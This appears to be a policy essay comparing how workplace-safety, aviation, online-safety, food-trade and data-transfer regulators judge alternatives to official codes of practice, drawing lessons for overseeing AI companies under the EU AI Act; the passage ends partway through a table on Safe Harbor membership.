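The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allows the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, to approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on employers' duties. HSE must first consult other public bodies and get a minister's consent. It can approve all or part of a code that someone else wrote, so an industry's own programme can become official, but HSE approves it as guidance for everyone the duty covers, not just its author.

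An employer doesn't commit an offence merely by departing from an approved code, but under section 17 the departure changes what the prosecution has to prove in a criminal trial.

Suppose regulations require a factory to keep the guard on a metal press in working order, and an approved code advises a weekly check by hand. The factory has fitted a sensor that should stop the press whenever the guard moves, so it checks by hand only once a month. An inspector objects, and HSE prosecutes.

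Without an approved code, the prosecution would have to prove that the guard was not in working order, perhaps by calling an engineer. With the code, it only has to prove that the advice about weekly checks is relevant to the state of the guard and that the factory didn't follow it, which is much easier. The factory's own monthly log establishes the second point. The court must then take it as proved that the guard was not in working order, unless the factory satisfies the court that it met the requirement in another way. To do that, the factory needs the sensor's test records and probably an engineer of its own. If it never kept records, the court may convict it even if the sensor worked perfectly.

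The burden of proof shifts only for the matter the code's advice covers. The prosecution still has to prove everything else, for example that the company was responsible for the press.

HSE puts the rule more simply, saying that an employer that did not follow the relevant part of a code will have to show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE also says that following a code's advice is enough to comply on the matters the code covers. Section 17 does not guarantee this, because it deals only with failures to follow a code. An employer that does follow one is therefore relying on HSE's stated position, though HSE would find it hard to justify prosecuting someone for taking its advice.

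HSE's guidance on proof explains that where a statute says an employer "shall" do something, the employer cannot defend itself by arguing that compliance was impracticable or even impossible. If the factory dropped the weekly checks because they interrupted production, it still has to show that the guard worked.

The law firm Howes Percival, in *Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice*, advises employers to follow approved codes because proving compliance by other means "will be very difficult". The firm offers no figures, and lawyers have good reason to be cautious on a client's behalf. The difficulty must also vary with the method, since a sensor that records every test gives an employer much better evidence than a foreman's informal checks.

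Sections 16 and 17 don't require an employer to tell HSE about its alternative method or wait for permission to use it. An unsound method may therefore stay in use until an inspector notices it or somebody gets hurt. After an accident, the employer has to persuade the court that its method was adequate even though it appears to have failed.

### Aviation: approval before use

European aviation law requires an operator to show that its own method complies before using it. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopts "acceptable means of compliance" to illustrate how an airline, airport or training school can obey the binding regulations. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* explains that these are not binding but carry a presumption of compliance, so national authorities must accept that an operator who follows them is obeying the law. An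 operator that proposes "alternative means of compliance" loses the presumption. EASA's *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?* tells operators that the burden of proof "rests fully with you".

*Alternative Means of Compliance*, a page from the Polish aviation authority, describes how an operator can get its own method accepted. The operator submits a full description of the method, any changes to its manuals, and an assessment showing that the method still meets the binding rules. The authority analyses the documents and inspects the operator if necessary. If it is satisfied, it tells the operator to go ahead and notifies EASA and the other member states. EASA may then assess the method positively, or recommend that the authority examine it further or revoke it immediately.

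This gives a second regulator a chance to catch a wrong acceptance, although the operator may already be using the method by then. It is hard to tell how thorough the second check is. The Polish authority says that EASA publishes its positive assessments, but EASA says in a disclaimer that its published list is not "any form of assessment, judgement or acceptance" by the agency.

Each approval covers one operator, so a second airline that wants to use the same method has to apply to its own authority. *Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, explains that this is because the authority must check that the method suits the organisation adopting it. An authority can also issue its own alternatives for general use, and Finnish organisations may adopt Traficom's without separate permission.

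Aviation authorities must also decide whether to measure a substitute against the law or against the official method. EASA asks operators to demonstrate compliance with the rules. Traficom also asks for a documented risk analysis concluding that the alternative is at least as safe as EASA's method. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, tells airlines in its seminar slides, *Alternative Means of Compliance* (2025), that an alternative must be as safe as EASA's method, not just sufficiently safe.

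Airlines in these countries may use a method other than the official one only if it provides at least the same level of safety. The authority would reject an airline's argument that EASA's method is safer than the law requires, which is roughly Meta's complaint about the Code. This approach gives the authority something definite to compare the airline's method with. A procedure that specifies where each person stands leaves much less room for argument than a rule that requires an airline to refuel "safely".

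### Refuelling a Fokker 50 with passengers on board

The Swedish slides include four alternative methods approved for Amapola, a regional airline with twelve Fokker 50 propeller aircraft. The clearest example is for refuelling with passengers on board, when a fire could require a rapid evacuation.

Under the standard precautions, which the UK CAA reproduces in *AMC1 CAT.OP.MPA.195 Refuelling/defuelling with passengers embarking, on board or disembarking*, a qualified person should stay at a specified location throughout. The airline Amapola said the European version would have required an extra person to stand between the cockpit and the fuelling staff as a go-between. On a Fokker 50, they are nine metres apart. Amapola argued that the go-between added no safety. It also acknowledged that it would save a lot of money by not hiring someone for the job, and that it needed to refuel with passengers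 on board to keep to its 20-minute stops.

Transportstyrelsen accepted a different procedure:

- A qualified person sits on the flight deck, supervises the refuelling and does nothing else meanwhile.
- That person has direct access to the communication system, can see the fuelling staff, and can speak or signal to them through an unlocked window.
- The fuelling staff train in the airline's procedure and make contact with the flight deck before they start.
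- Nobody loads or unloads baggage or cargo during refuelling.
- The aircraft takes no more than 4,000 kg of fuel, to avoid overfilling.

Amapola would fail a rule-by-rule test because it has dropped the go-between. It has a good case under an outcome test, because the go-between was there to pass on a warning without delay, and two people who can see and hear each other can do that directly. The last two conditions add further protection by removing some of the activity around the aircraft and reducing the chance of a spill.

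The argument depends on the nine metres, because on a large jet the supervisor might not be able to see the fuelling point from the cockpit, and the same procedure could be dangerous. Individual approval therefore makes sense even when another authority has already accepted something similar. Transport Malta's published list, *Alternative Means of Compliance (EASA IRs AltMoCs)*, includes an approved alternative to part of the same refuelling provision, but it gives only the reference and the subject, so a reader can't tell whether the Maltese operator found the same solution.

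Another of Amapola's alternatives relied on the airline's history. Amapola wanted to choose alternate airports using a table normally reserved for airlines that can communicate with their aircraft in real time throughout the flight, but it did not have the equipment. It promised to carry contingency fuel equal to at least 7% of the planned trip fuel and to plan no flight longer than five hours, among other measures. It also reviewed all its flights over the previous ten years and found that it had never needed such communication.

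At Amapola's present rate of about 10,000 flights a year, ten years would be roughly 100,000 flights. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, if no events occur in 100,000 independent trials, the true rate is below about three in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The airline could therefore still need the missing communication about once every three years, and the extra fuel still matters. But this record is far better evidence than an AI developer can usually offer, since each new model starts with no record of use.

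The approval for pilot training is harder to defend. The only Fokker 50 simulator with EASA approval cannot show the instructor how the forces on the aircraft compare with its certified limits. An upgrade would have been very expensive and put the simulator out of use for one or two months. Transportstyrelsen instead accepted more theory, extra hours in the simulator and exercises in which the instructor demonstrates recoveries from dangerous attitudes. These may well produce better pilots, but the instructor still can't see whether a pilot's recovery would have overstressed a real aircraft. The slides do not compare how pilots perform after the two kinds of training. When only one simulator exists, an authority will find it hard to ignore the consequences of refusing.

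### The Online Safety Act: an explanation on file

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires search services and platforms where users share content to protect people from illegal material and children from harmful material. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, writes the codes. The first, on illegal content, came into force on 17 March 2025, according to law firm HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice is now in force*. The firm's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) gives 25 July 2025 as the date for the children's code for search services.

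A company that takes the measures a code recommends for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with that duty. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* calls this a "safe harbour". It is stronger than the protection British employers have because it is in the statute itself. Ofcom adds that the Act requires the measures to be clear and detailed enough for companies to know what they involve. Without that precision, a safe harbour would be risky for the public because a company could claim its protection based on a vague promise. Much of the EU Code, with its "appropriate" safeguards, would be too vague to serve as a safe harbour.

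A platform that uses alternative measures must keep a written record. Section 23, in the part of the Act headed *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, specifies what the record must contain:

- the applicable measures in the code that the platform has not taken;
- the measures it has taken instead;
- how those measures amount to compliance with the duty;
- how it has had regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy.

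The British record resembles the gap analysis that the European Commission suggests to AI companies, but it is compulsory and must connect each alternative to the legal duty. For the main duties on illegal content and children's safety, the platform must also state whether its alternatives cover every area of the service for which the code has measures. Taylor Wessing's *Record keeping and review requirements under the UK's Online Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, lists algorithm design and content moderation among these areas. If a code recommended changes to the algorithm that chooses what children see, and a platform hired more moderators instead, the platform would have to record that it had done nothing about the algorithm.

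When Ofcom assesses the alternative, it must consider this coverage, as well as any safeguards for free expression and privacy. A platform that deleted every doubtful post might remove nearly all illegal content and still protect free expression badly. Parliament thus decided in advance some of the purposes that count. But section 49, which governs these assessments, does not require Ofcom to ask whether the alternative works as well as the measure it replaced. The platform has to comply with the duty, and under the Act Ofcom judges how much protection that takes.

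The platform does not need approval before it starts, and it does not have to send Ofcom its explanation. The largest platforms must give Ofcom their risk assessments, but not their records of alternative measures. Ofcom will normally see those records only if it asks.

Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2025) says companies should write their records in simple language, date every update and be able to hand the records over quickly. They should keep superseded versions for at least three years unless they have already given them to Ofcom. After an incident, Ofcom can then compare a company's explanation with what the company wrote beforehand, which makes it harder to invent a justification later. Companies must also review their compliance regularly and after any significant change to the service.

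The maximum fine for breaching these record-keeping and review duties is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can therefore fine a platform that has no explanation for its alternative without first proving that the alternative doesn't work. This helps a regulator that can't easily measure harm, though it helps less when a platform's explanation is well written but wrong.

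Lawyers sometimes blur the distinction between the code and the duty here too. HSF Kramer's announcement says companies must implement the specific measures in the illegal content codes, although the firm's summary of the children's code correctly explains that companies may use alternatives.

### Who has to prove what, and when

| | Workplace safety | Aviation | Online safety |
|---|---|---|---|
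| Effect of following the code | HSE regards it as enough | Authorities must presume compliance | Ofcom must treat it as compliance |
| What a firm must do if it departs from the code | Satisfy a court, if prosecuted, that it met the duty another way | Satisfy the authority that it meets the rules | Record how its measures meet the duty |
| When somebody outside the firm judges the alternative | After use begins, if at all | Before use | After use begins, if at all |
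| Must the firm tell the regulator unprompted? | No | Yes | No |
| What the public can see | The court's decision, if there is a case | Lists of approved alternatives, usually without the reasons | Nothing the Act obliges the platform to publish about its alternatives |

Inconclusive evidence affects firms differently under these arrangements. An airline that cannot show its method is safe has to keep using the official one. An employer in the same position can carry on, but will lose on that point if HSE prosecutes. A platform has to give an explanation, but section 49 has no equivalent of the workplace rule that a court treats a matter as proved because the firm departed from the code, so Ofcom would probably have to build much of the case itself.

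Approval before use is most attractive where a mistake could kill many people, because it doesn't rely on an accident to reveal that a method was wrongly accepted. But the authority needs enough expert staff to keep up with applications, since delays hold back improvements as well as bad ideas. Aviation authorities manage this partly because most alternatives are small. Amapola, for example, changed where one person sits and left the rest of the airline's safety rules in place. An AI company that offers its whole safety framework instead of the Code gives the AI Office far more to assess. The AI Act requires the company to report to the AI Office, but not to wait for approval. The AI Office would find it easier to follow the aviation example if it judged individual departures from the Code, each with its own evidence.

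### How often firms use alternatives

Of the three systems, only aviation has useful public figures, and they are patchy. The Polish authority lists 20 accepted alternatives, nine in force and eleven expired. The expired ones all concerned airports, and at least seven of them extended deadlines for training or emergency exercises. Malta lists eight approvals, on subjects as minor as how an airline keeps track of the pages in its manual. EASA publishes a list for the whole EU but warns that it may be incomplete or out of date.

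These lists show that operators use the option, mostly for narrow technical points. They include only approvals, so they omit applications that authorities refused and operators who gave up before applying. A high approval rate would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that authorities are lenient or that they discourage weak applications early.

Some alternatives end because the authority no longer needs them. In *CAA Decision to revoke AltMoC pursuant to UK Reg (EU) No 965/2012* (2023), the UK CAA revoked two that it had accepted as temporary measures during the Covid pandemic, both in place by the end of 2020. The Polish alternatives that expired had fixed end dates, so an authority does not have to remember that a temporary arrangement still exists.

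Other alternatives become official methods. UK CAA's *Decision revoking Alternative Means of Compliance, for UK Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2024) revoked fifteen alternatives because the regulator had adopted them as official means of compliance. These were general alternatives from the regulator itself, not proposals from single airlines, but national authorities also report alternatives to EASA, which considers making them official after consultation. An alternative can therefore improve the code for everyone, provided that the regulator learns of it.

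The other two systems appear to have no published counts. HSE could not easily produce one, because employers don't have to report departures from a code. Ofcom could ask platforms for their records and count the alternatives in them, but that would not show how many of the alternatives work.

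## Food trade: accepting a different inspection system

A country that wants to export meat asks the importing country to accept its whole inspection system, including its laws, laboratories and slaughterhouse inspectors. That system is closer in scale to an AI company's safety framework than to Amapola's refuelling procedure. The applicant is a government rather than a firm, but the importer's regulator, like the AI Office, must judge from a distance how well somebody else controls a risk.

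### The importer's chosen level of protection

In 1994 the countries founding the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on rules for measures that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and contaminated food. Article 4 of these rules, which are part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers equivalence. An importing country must accept an exporting country's measures, even if they differ from its own, if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's "appropriate level" of protection. The exporter must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing.

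The importing country chooses the appropriate level of protection. One country may tolerate some salmonella on raw chicken because people cook it, while another wants almost none. An exporter claiming equivalence must accept that level but can choose how to reach it.

The AI Act similarly lets companies choose their methods, but it sets no level of protection for them to meet, and even the Code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that offers a substitute therefore has to argue both how much protection is enough and how much its framework provides.

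Under Article 4, the importer "shall accept" measures that pass the test, but in practice the importer both sets the level of protection and judges the evidence. A government that wants to keep foreign chicken out can describe its level of protection so vaguely that no exporter can prove it meets that level.

The US Congress barred the Department of Agriculture (USDA) from spending money on rules to admit Chinese poultry, and China challenged this at the WTO. According to the legal scholar Regan (2012), the case could have been a landmark, but the litigation never addressed what Article 4 means for a system of equivalence approvals or what scientific justification such a system needs.

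### The objective basis of comparison

Few countries express their level of protection as a number. Under the *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003), from the international food standards body Codex Alimentarius, an exporter can instead show that its measures have the same effect as the importer's own measures for the same purpose. To make this possible, the importer should specify an "objective basis of comparison" by explaining what its measure is for, how the measure contributes to the level of protection and, where possible, how far it controls the hazard.

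The choice of basis can determine the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an importing country requires slaughterhouses to wash chickens in a disinfectant, which cuts the share carrying salmonella from 20% to 2%. The exporting country vaccinates its flocks, so only 3% of its chickens carry salmonella when they reach the slaughterhouse. Its slaughterhouses chill the birds in cold air without washing them, which halves the share to 1.5%.

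If the two countries compare contamination when the chickens leave the slaughterhouse, the exporter's system is slightly better. If they compare how much contamination the slaughterhouse removes, the exporter fails, because its chilling removes only 50% while the importer's wash removes 90%. The first comparison is right if the purpose is to protect people who eat chicken. But vaccination may fail one year, so an importer that sees the wash as a safeguard against infected flocks has some reason to care about the second.

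An AI company could have the same argument with the AI Office. One company might remove dangerous biology texts from its training data, while another trains on everything and blocks dangerous answers. Comparing their filters would favour the second company, even if the first company's model contained no dangerous information. Comparing how much each finished model helps a novice with dangerous biology would be fairer. The AI Office would have to specify this measurement before the companies ran their tests, or each would choose the one that suited it.

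Governments can't compare some parts of their food safety systems by contamination rate. For example, an inspector's legal power to close a slaughterhouse matters a great deal, but two governments can only describe such powers to each other and argue about whether they are equivalent.

The Codex guidelines do not settle such arguments. According to a drafting record published by FAO, the UN's food agency, the committee discussed at length how countries should resolve disagreements over an application, and decided that this was beyond the scope of the guidelines. It also deleted a statement that the dialogue on the basis of comparison was meant to reach agreement. An importer can therefore follow the recommended steps and still disagree with the exporter about what to measure.

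### How the United States approves foreign meat inspection

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), an agency of USDA, decides which countries may export meat, poultry and egg products to the United States. FSIS's *Equivalence Process Guidance* sets out the procedure for a country applying for the first time:

1. The country's government makes a written request.
2. It answers a questionnaire, called the Self-Reporting Tool, and supplies supporting documents.
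3. FSIS reviews the answers and documents.
4. FSIS auditors visit the country to check that its inspection system works as described.

If FSIS is satisfied, it publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, to list the country as eligible. Listing a country requires changing the regulations, so the public learns of the proposed approval before it takes effect.

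An FSIS presentation for applicants gives two conditions for approval. The foreign system must meet all US import requirements "in an equivalent manner", and it must "cumulatively" provide the level of public health protection that the United States achieves at home. The first condition resembles a rule-by-rule test, while the second tests the outcome of the whole system. A country could have a counterpart to every US rule and still fail the second condition because each of its controls is a little weaker.

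The phrase about the level attained at home also matters, because US slaughterhouses sometimes break the rules and US inspectors sometimes miss it. If FSIS compared foreign practice with perfect compliance with US rules, the United States would fail, and so would almost every other country. A fair assessment of an AI company outside the Code would likewise compare it with what signatories achieve in practice. The AI Office is well placed to make this comparison because it receives signatories' reports on their models.

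FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* describes three checks that continue after approval for as long as a country exports.

| Check | What FSIS examines | Where the evidence comes from | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Answers to the questionnaire, lists of certified plants, testing programmes, the previous year's results and the response to violations | The exporting government | Recurring |
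| On-site audit | Whether the country still maintains an equivalent system | FSIS auditors' visits | At least once every three years |
| Re-inspection at the port of entry | The meat itself | FSIS inspectors | Every shipment |

The document review is the broadest check, but FSIS has to rely on what the exporting government tells it. Port inspectors rely far less on what others tell them, but they see only the finished product. They can find contamination but can't tell whether a vet examined the animal before slaughter. Auditors can watch the vet at work, though plant staff will usually be more careful while the auditors are there.

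FSIS re-inspects every shipment by checking its certificates, labels and general condition, and it selects some shipments for closer examination and laboratory tests. It can adjust how many it selects, so it can respond to a suspicion without closing the market.

FSIS has also tied how often it audits countries to their performance. Under a plan reported by Food Safety News (2013), it would audit countries that were "performing well" every three years, average performers every two and those performing "adequately" every year. FSIS could add an audit for cause, for example if a country's meat repeatedly failed inspection at the port. Chris Waldrop of the Consumer Federation of America objected that FSIS had presented no data to justify the change, and said the agency needed regular visits to verify what countries reported about themselves.

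When the number of auditors is limited, it is sensible to send them where the problems are. But the plan depends on knowing which countries perform well, and a good inspection system could deteriorate unnoticed over three years if the port checks miss the problem.

If a country exports none of an approved product to the United States for three years or more, FSIS must reinstate its equivalence before trade can resume. According to FSIS's *Determining Initial and Reinstating the Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*, reinstatement involves a fresh review of the questionnaire and documents, and may require an audit. It doesn't require another change in the regulations, because the country is still on the list of approved countries. The list therefore shows which countries have been approved, but not whether FSIS has checked their inspection systems recently.

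USDA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has audited FSIS itself. An early report examined whether FSIS had kept its import controls intact when it reorganised in 1997, and OIG planned later phases on port inspections and first approvals of new countries. In a later audit, OIG and FSIS disagreed over what "oversight" meant. FSIS pointed to its document reviews, audits and port inspections, which are checks on foreign governments. OIG replied that it meant FSIS's controls over its own equivalence programme.

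The auditors' distinction matters because a regulator can collect every questionnaire on time and still judge the answers inconsistently, which only someone who compares its decisions across applicants will notice. Checking the AI Office this way would require letting an outside auditor see several companies' confidential submissions and check whether officials had demanded the same evidence from each.

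### From "at least equal to" to "equivalent"

The United States began its programme for assessing foreign plants in 1967. At first, according to a Federal Register notice (2013), USDA inspected individual foreign establishments to see whether they were "at least equal to" comparable American ones. It stationed officials in eight foreign countries, including Argentina and Denmark. In 1988 it recalled all its overseas auditors to Washington and continued with visits based on earlier audit findings and port inspection results.

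The WTO rules introduced the concept of equivalence in 1994, and Congress replaced "at least equal to" with "equivalent" in the meat inspection law when it implemented the trade agreements. The change did not in principle lower the standard, although the old phrase sounds stricter because it sets a minimum. FSIS still requires the level of protection that the United States attains at home.

The greater change was in what the agency compares. An official who asks whether a foreign plant is at least equal to an American one will naturally look at its floors, drains and staffing. Suppose government inspectors examine every carcass in the United States, while in the exporting country company employees do it under a government vet's supervision. The foreign plant looks inferior on staffing, but the exporting country has a good argument for equivalence if it can show that the company employees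 miss no more diseased carcasses than American inspectors do.

Accepting a different inspection system gives exporters more freedom but makes the regulator more dependent on the exporting government. Under the old approach, an American official could see a blocked drain, but now FSIS has to trust the exporting country's ministry to find blocked drains, make the owners clear them, and report honestly on whether it does. If the ministry's inspectors are corrupt, much of the evidence for equivalence becomes worthless.

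### Brazilian beef in 2017

FSIS faced this problem in Brazil. USDA opened the American market to Brazilian fresh beef in August 2016. In March 2017, Brazilian police raided several meat producers for allegedly bribing inspectors to certify meat that was rotten or tainted with salmonella, according to the National Law Review's *USDA Halts Brazilian Fresh Beef Imports Amid Safety Concerns* (2017).

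Several large importers imposed partial or total bans. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2017), food safety groups urged FSIS to do the same, but the agency instead began examining all Brazilian meat closely at the port. On 22 June, after about three months of these checks, USDA suspended imports of fresh beef from Brazil. USDA's *Perdue* (2017), which announced the suspension, reported that FSIS had refused entry to 11% of Brazilian fresh beef products.

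The refusal rate for other countries was 1%, according to AJOT's *U.S. halts beef imports from Brazil amid food safety concern*. Food Safety Magazine reported 106 refused lots, totaling 1.9 million pounds (about 860 tonnes). If those lots were 11% of the total, inspectors had examined roughly 960. At a 1% rate they would have refused about ten, so the difference was not due to chance.

The comparison still exaggerates how much worse Brazilian beef was. FSIS closely inspected every Brazilian lot but only some lots from elsewhere, and closer inspection finds more faults. The reasons for refusal also included animal health, so some of the refused beef may have posed little danger to people. But a failure rate of one lot in nine is enough to worry a regulator, even without a precise comparison.

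USDA stressed that none of the rejected lots reached the American market, and AgWired's *USDA Halts Imports of Fresh Brazilian Beef* repeated this. The statement is reassuring about the period after March, but it does not cover the beef that entered during the previous seven months, when FSIS was relying more heavily on certificates from Brazilian inspectors.

The port checks gave FSIS evidence that a bribed official in Brazil could not alter, and FSIS used it to correct an approval based largely on documents and visits. But FSIS stepped up the checks only after Brazilian police had exposed the alleged bribery. Its earlier audits and routine inspections had not led it to close the market.

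Testing the beef rather than banning it is easier to defend than the consumer groups allowed. An immediate ban would have protected people from the first day, but it would have treated honest and dishonest plants alike, and FSIS would have learned nothing about the beef. Examining the beef closely gave the agency strong grounds for the suspension. But the policy was safe only to the extent that port inspectors could detect whatever was wrong with the meat.

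A small random sample can detect common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If 11% of lots are bad, an inspector who picks 20 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.89²⁰). If only one lot in 10,000 is bad, the chance is about 1 in 500. Independent tests of AI models have the same limitation. Evaluators can quickly show that a safeguard often fails, but a few thousand trials without a failure reveal little about one that occurs once in ten million conversations.

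USDA said the suspension would stay in place until the Brazilian agriculture ministry took corrective action that USDA found satisfactory, so Brazil had to prove that it had fixed the problem. The market reopened in February 2020, after two years and eight months and further audits. FSIS had needed only about three months of port inspections to find that something was wrong, but it could not use border checks to confirm that Brazil had repaired its inspection service, because no beef was arriving to test.

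### Why the EU asked organic farmers abroad to follow its own rules

A port inspector can do much less to check organic food. An egg from a hen that went outdoors every day looks like any other egg, and finding no pesticide in an apple does not show how the farmer treated the soil. Shoppers who buy organic food are paying for how it was produced, so an outcome test of the product alone misses most of what they want.

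The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) defines an equivalent foreign system as one that meets the same objectives and principles as the EU's, with different rules that give "the same level of assurance of conformity." Equivalent assurance is harder to verify than a contamination rate.

The EU's current organic law, Regulation 2018/848, has applied since January 2022. Under it, a product can be imported as organic if it complies with the EU's own production rules or comes from a country whose system the EU recognises as equivalent. For imports that must follow EU rules, the Commission recognises control bodies, many of them private companies, which inspect farms abroad and issue certificates. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes a derogation for verification of consignments of organic products* calls this the "compliance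 regime".

Under the previous law, control bodies could also certify foreign farms against standards that the Commission had accepted as equivalent, so two neighbouring farms could sell to the EU under different private standards. The Commission had to judge both each standard and how carefully each control body applied it. Because farms choose and pay their control body, one with a more convenient standard could attract more customers. Requiring every control body to apply the EU's rules simplifies supervision and removes this competition.

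It also loses the benefit of equivalence, which is that farmers can use methods suited to where they live. For example, the law lets small farmers get certified as a group but restricts who can join. In its proposal, the Commission reports significant difficulties in setting up groups that meet the conditions, and warns that reorganising producers abroad could disrupt supplies to the EU. It proposes dropping the limit on members' turnover and allowing larger holdings.

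The EU has replaced the difficult question of whether two sets of rules are equivalent with the more familiar one of whether farmers follow a single set, but the Commission still has to catch those who don't. In December 2025 it widened the grounds for putting a product or country on its "high-risk" list. According to IOAS's *European Commission*, a notice from an organic accreditation body, the Commission can now act on suspected cases of serious or repeated non-compliance. Previously, the cases had to be established.

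### Herbaria and the organic logo

The EU kept equivalence for countries it had already recognised, including the United States. Herbaria, a German company, then challenged the effect of this on competition. According to the Organic Trade Association, an American industry group, Herbaria made a supplement from fruit-based ingredients with added vitamins and iron. German authorities told the company to remove the EU organic logo and references to organic production from the product, because EU rules allow producers to add these nutrients to organic products only when the law requires it.

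Herbaria replied that the EU treated a comparable American product better, as MTR Legal's *ECJ on Vegan Schnitzel and Organic Logo* explains. The United States had different rules on additives, but the EU recognised its system as equivalent, so the American product could carry the logo that Herbaria had lost. Recognising the American system as a whole had put Herbaria at a disadvantage on one rule.

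In case C-240/23, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 October 2024 that an imported food may carry the EU organic logo only if it complies with all the requirements of EU law (*Labelling of organic products*, 2024). It is not enough that the EU recognises the exporting country's rules as equivalent. In principle, the import may not use terms such as "organic" either, although it may carry its own country's organic logo even if that logo contains the word.

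The Court ended the unequal treatment by taking the logo away from the American product. Herbaria's supplement still broke the EU rule on additives, so the company did not get the logo back.

If shoppers take the EU logo to mean that a product meets every EU rule, putting it on an equivalent product misleads them, even if the product is just as good. The foreign logo doesn't imply that the product meets every EU rule. The same distinction would suit AI companies outside the Code. The AI Office could accept a company's framework as adequate under the Act without letting the company advertise that it follows the Code.

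The ban on the word "organic" caused a practical problem, however. Some of the recognised countries have no organic logo of their own. Their exporters could have sold food as organic under the import rules, but without being allowed to label it as organic, they would have had no way to tell European shoppers that it was.

### Where recognition stands at the end of 2026

In December 2025, the Commission proposed letting products from recognised countries use the word "organic" again. They could also carry the EU logo if they met additional production and control requirements. These would cover living soil, animal welfare and processing with few artificial inputs, which the Commission considers especially important to EU organic farming.

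IFOAM's *EU Commission’s proposal to revise the organic regulation*, a statement from the international organic movement, objected that these conditions undermine the principle of equivalence. The objection has some force. If animal welfare is one of the purposes of organic farming and a country's rules fall short on it, the EU was generous to call that country's system equivalent. If the rules don't fall short, the extra condition is hard to justify as consumer protection.

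The measures were also explicitly meant to protect European farmers. The European Parliament's *Organic products* (2026), which announced a committee's support in July, said they sought to protect EU production from "unfair external competition" and increase consumer trust. The two aims can coincide, since a farmer who pays for better animal welfare is at a disadvantage if a cheaper import carries the same logo. But an authority that also wants to protect local producers has a reason to find differences important. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, citing urgency.

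Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 20 October 2026 that keeps the main bargain, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to update rules on organic farming* (2026). The Commission had also wanted to allow the logo on food processed in the EU when ingredients from recognised countries made up no more than 5% of the agricultural ingredients, even if those ingredients did not meet the extra requirements. The negotiators removed that exception.

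Eleven countries, including Argentina, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have recognition that expires on 31 December 2026. The new law would extend it to 31 December 2036. Parliament approved the law on 24 November by 486 votes to 39, with 140 abstentions, but the Council still had to endorse it (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens organic logo rules for imports, doubles exemptions for small sellers*, 2026). Another Brussels Times article that day, *European 'organic' logo subject to new requirements for imported products* (2026), described the extension as already made. But the extension takes legal effect only once the Council has endorsed the law and the regulation has entered into force, the day after its official publication.

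These countries were supposed to move from the old one-sided recognitions to negotiated trade agreements by the expiry date. The Council authorised talks in June 2021, but in December 2025 the Commission was still holding technical exchanges. It said these had progressed at different speeds because legal systems and consumers' ideas of organic farming differ. The EU had already postponed the deadline once, from the end of 2025, and the Commission asked for ten more years to avoid disrupting trade.

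An expiry date meant to force a fresh decision puts little pressure on either side if both expect an extension. European food companies rely on imported organic ingredients, so letting recognition lapse would have hurt them as well as the exporters. Giving each country a shorter extension, tied to progress in its talks, would have kept more of the pressure on. If the AI Office set an expiry date for a company's substitute, it would have the same problem once many European businesses depended on the company's models.

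## Data transfers: from self-certification to essential equivalence

Once a European's messages reach a server in California, their safety depends on American companies, courts and intelligence agencies, because no inspector can check them at a port as FSIS checks beef. EU law therefore restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country by finding that it protects the data adequately. The Commission has made three such findings for the United States, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two.

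### What an adequacy decision permits

An adequacy decision is a binding finding that a country, or part of its economy, adequately protects personal data. European companies may then send data there without further authorisation. Without an adequacy decision, they usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the recipient. The exporter must check whether the recipient can honour those terms under local law.

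Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, tells the Commission what to consider:

- the rule of law, human rights, the country's privacy rules, its authorities' access to data, and people's ability to enforce their rights;
- whether independent supervisory authorities exist and work effectively;
- the country's international commitments.

The list does not include the value of trade. The Commission must monitor the country continuously and review each decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, without retroactive effect.

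### Safe Harbor: joining by letter

The Commission made its first finding on the United States in July 2000, under an older directive with similar rules. The country had no general privacy law for companies, so the Commission approved seven principles that the US Department of Commerce had published for companies to adopt voluntarily. They covered matters such as telling people why a company wanted their data, keeping the data secure and resolving complaints. The arrangement was called Safe Harbor.

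A company joined Safe Harbor by sending the US Department of Commerce a letter, signed by one of its officers, that described its privacy policy and named an independent body to hear complaints. It gained the benefits from the day it certified itself, before any official had to check the policy. According to the department's *U.S.-EU Safe Harbor Overview*, the company had to renew its certification every year, and European exporters could look the company up on a public list. If it broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could take action against it for deceiving the public.

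California's law on AI frameworks also makes a company answerable for its own published promises. Safe Harbor was stricter in one respect, because every company had to promise to follow the same principles.

### What an outsider found on the list

In October 2008 Chris Connolly, a director of the consultancy Galexia, downloaded the Safe Harbor list and checked every organisation on it. For *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), he checked some basic facts about membership and tested compliance with only one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and dispute resolution.

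| Successive test | Organisations remaining |
|---|---|
| Entry on the list | 1,597 |
| Current member that handles European data, with duplicates removed | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy, if online, is reachable and mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy gives information on who resolves disputes | 646 |
| Dispute service is affordable | 539 |
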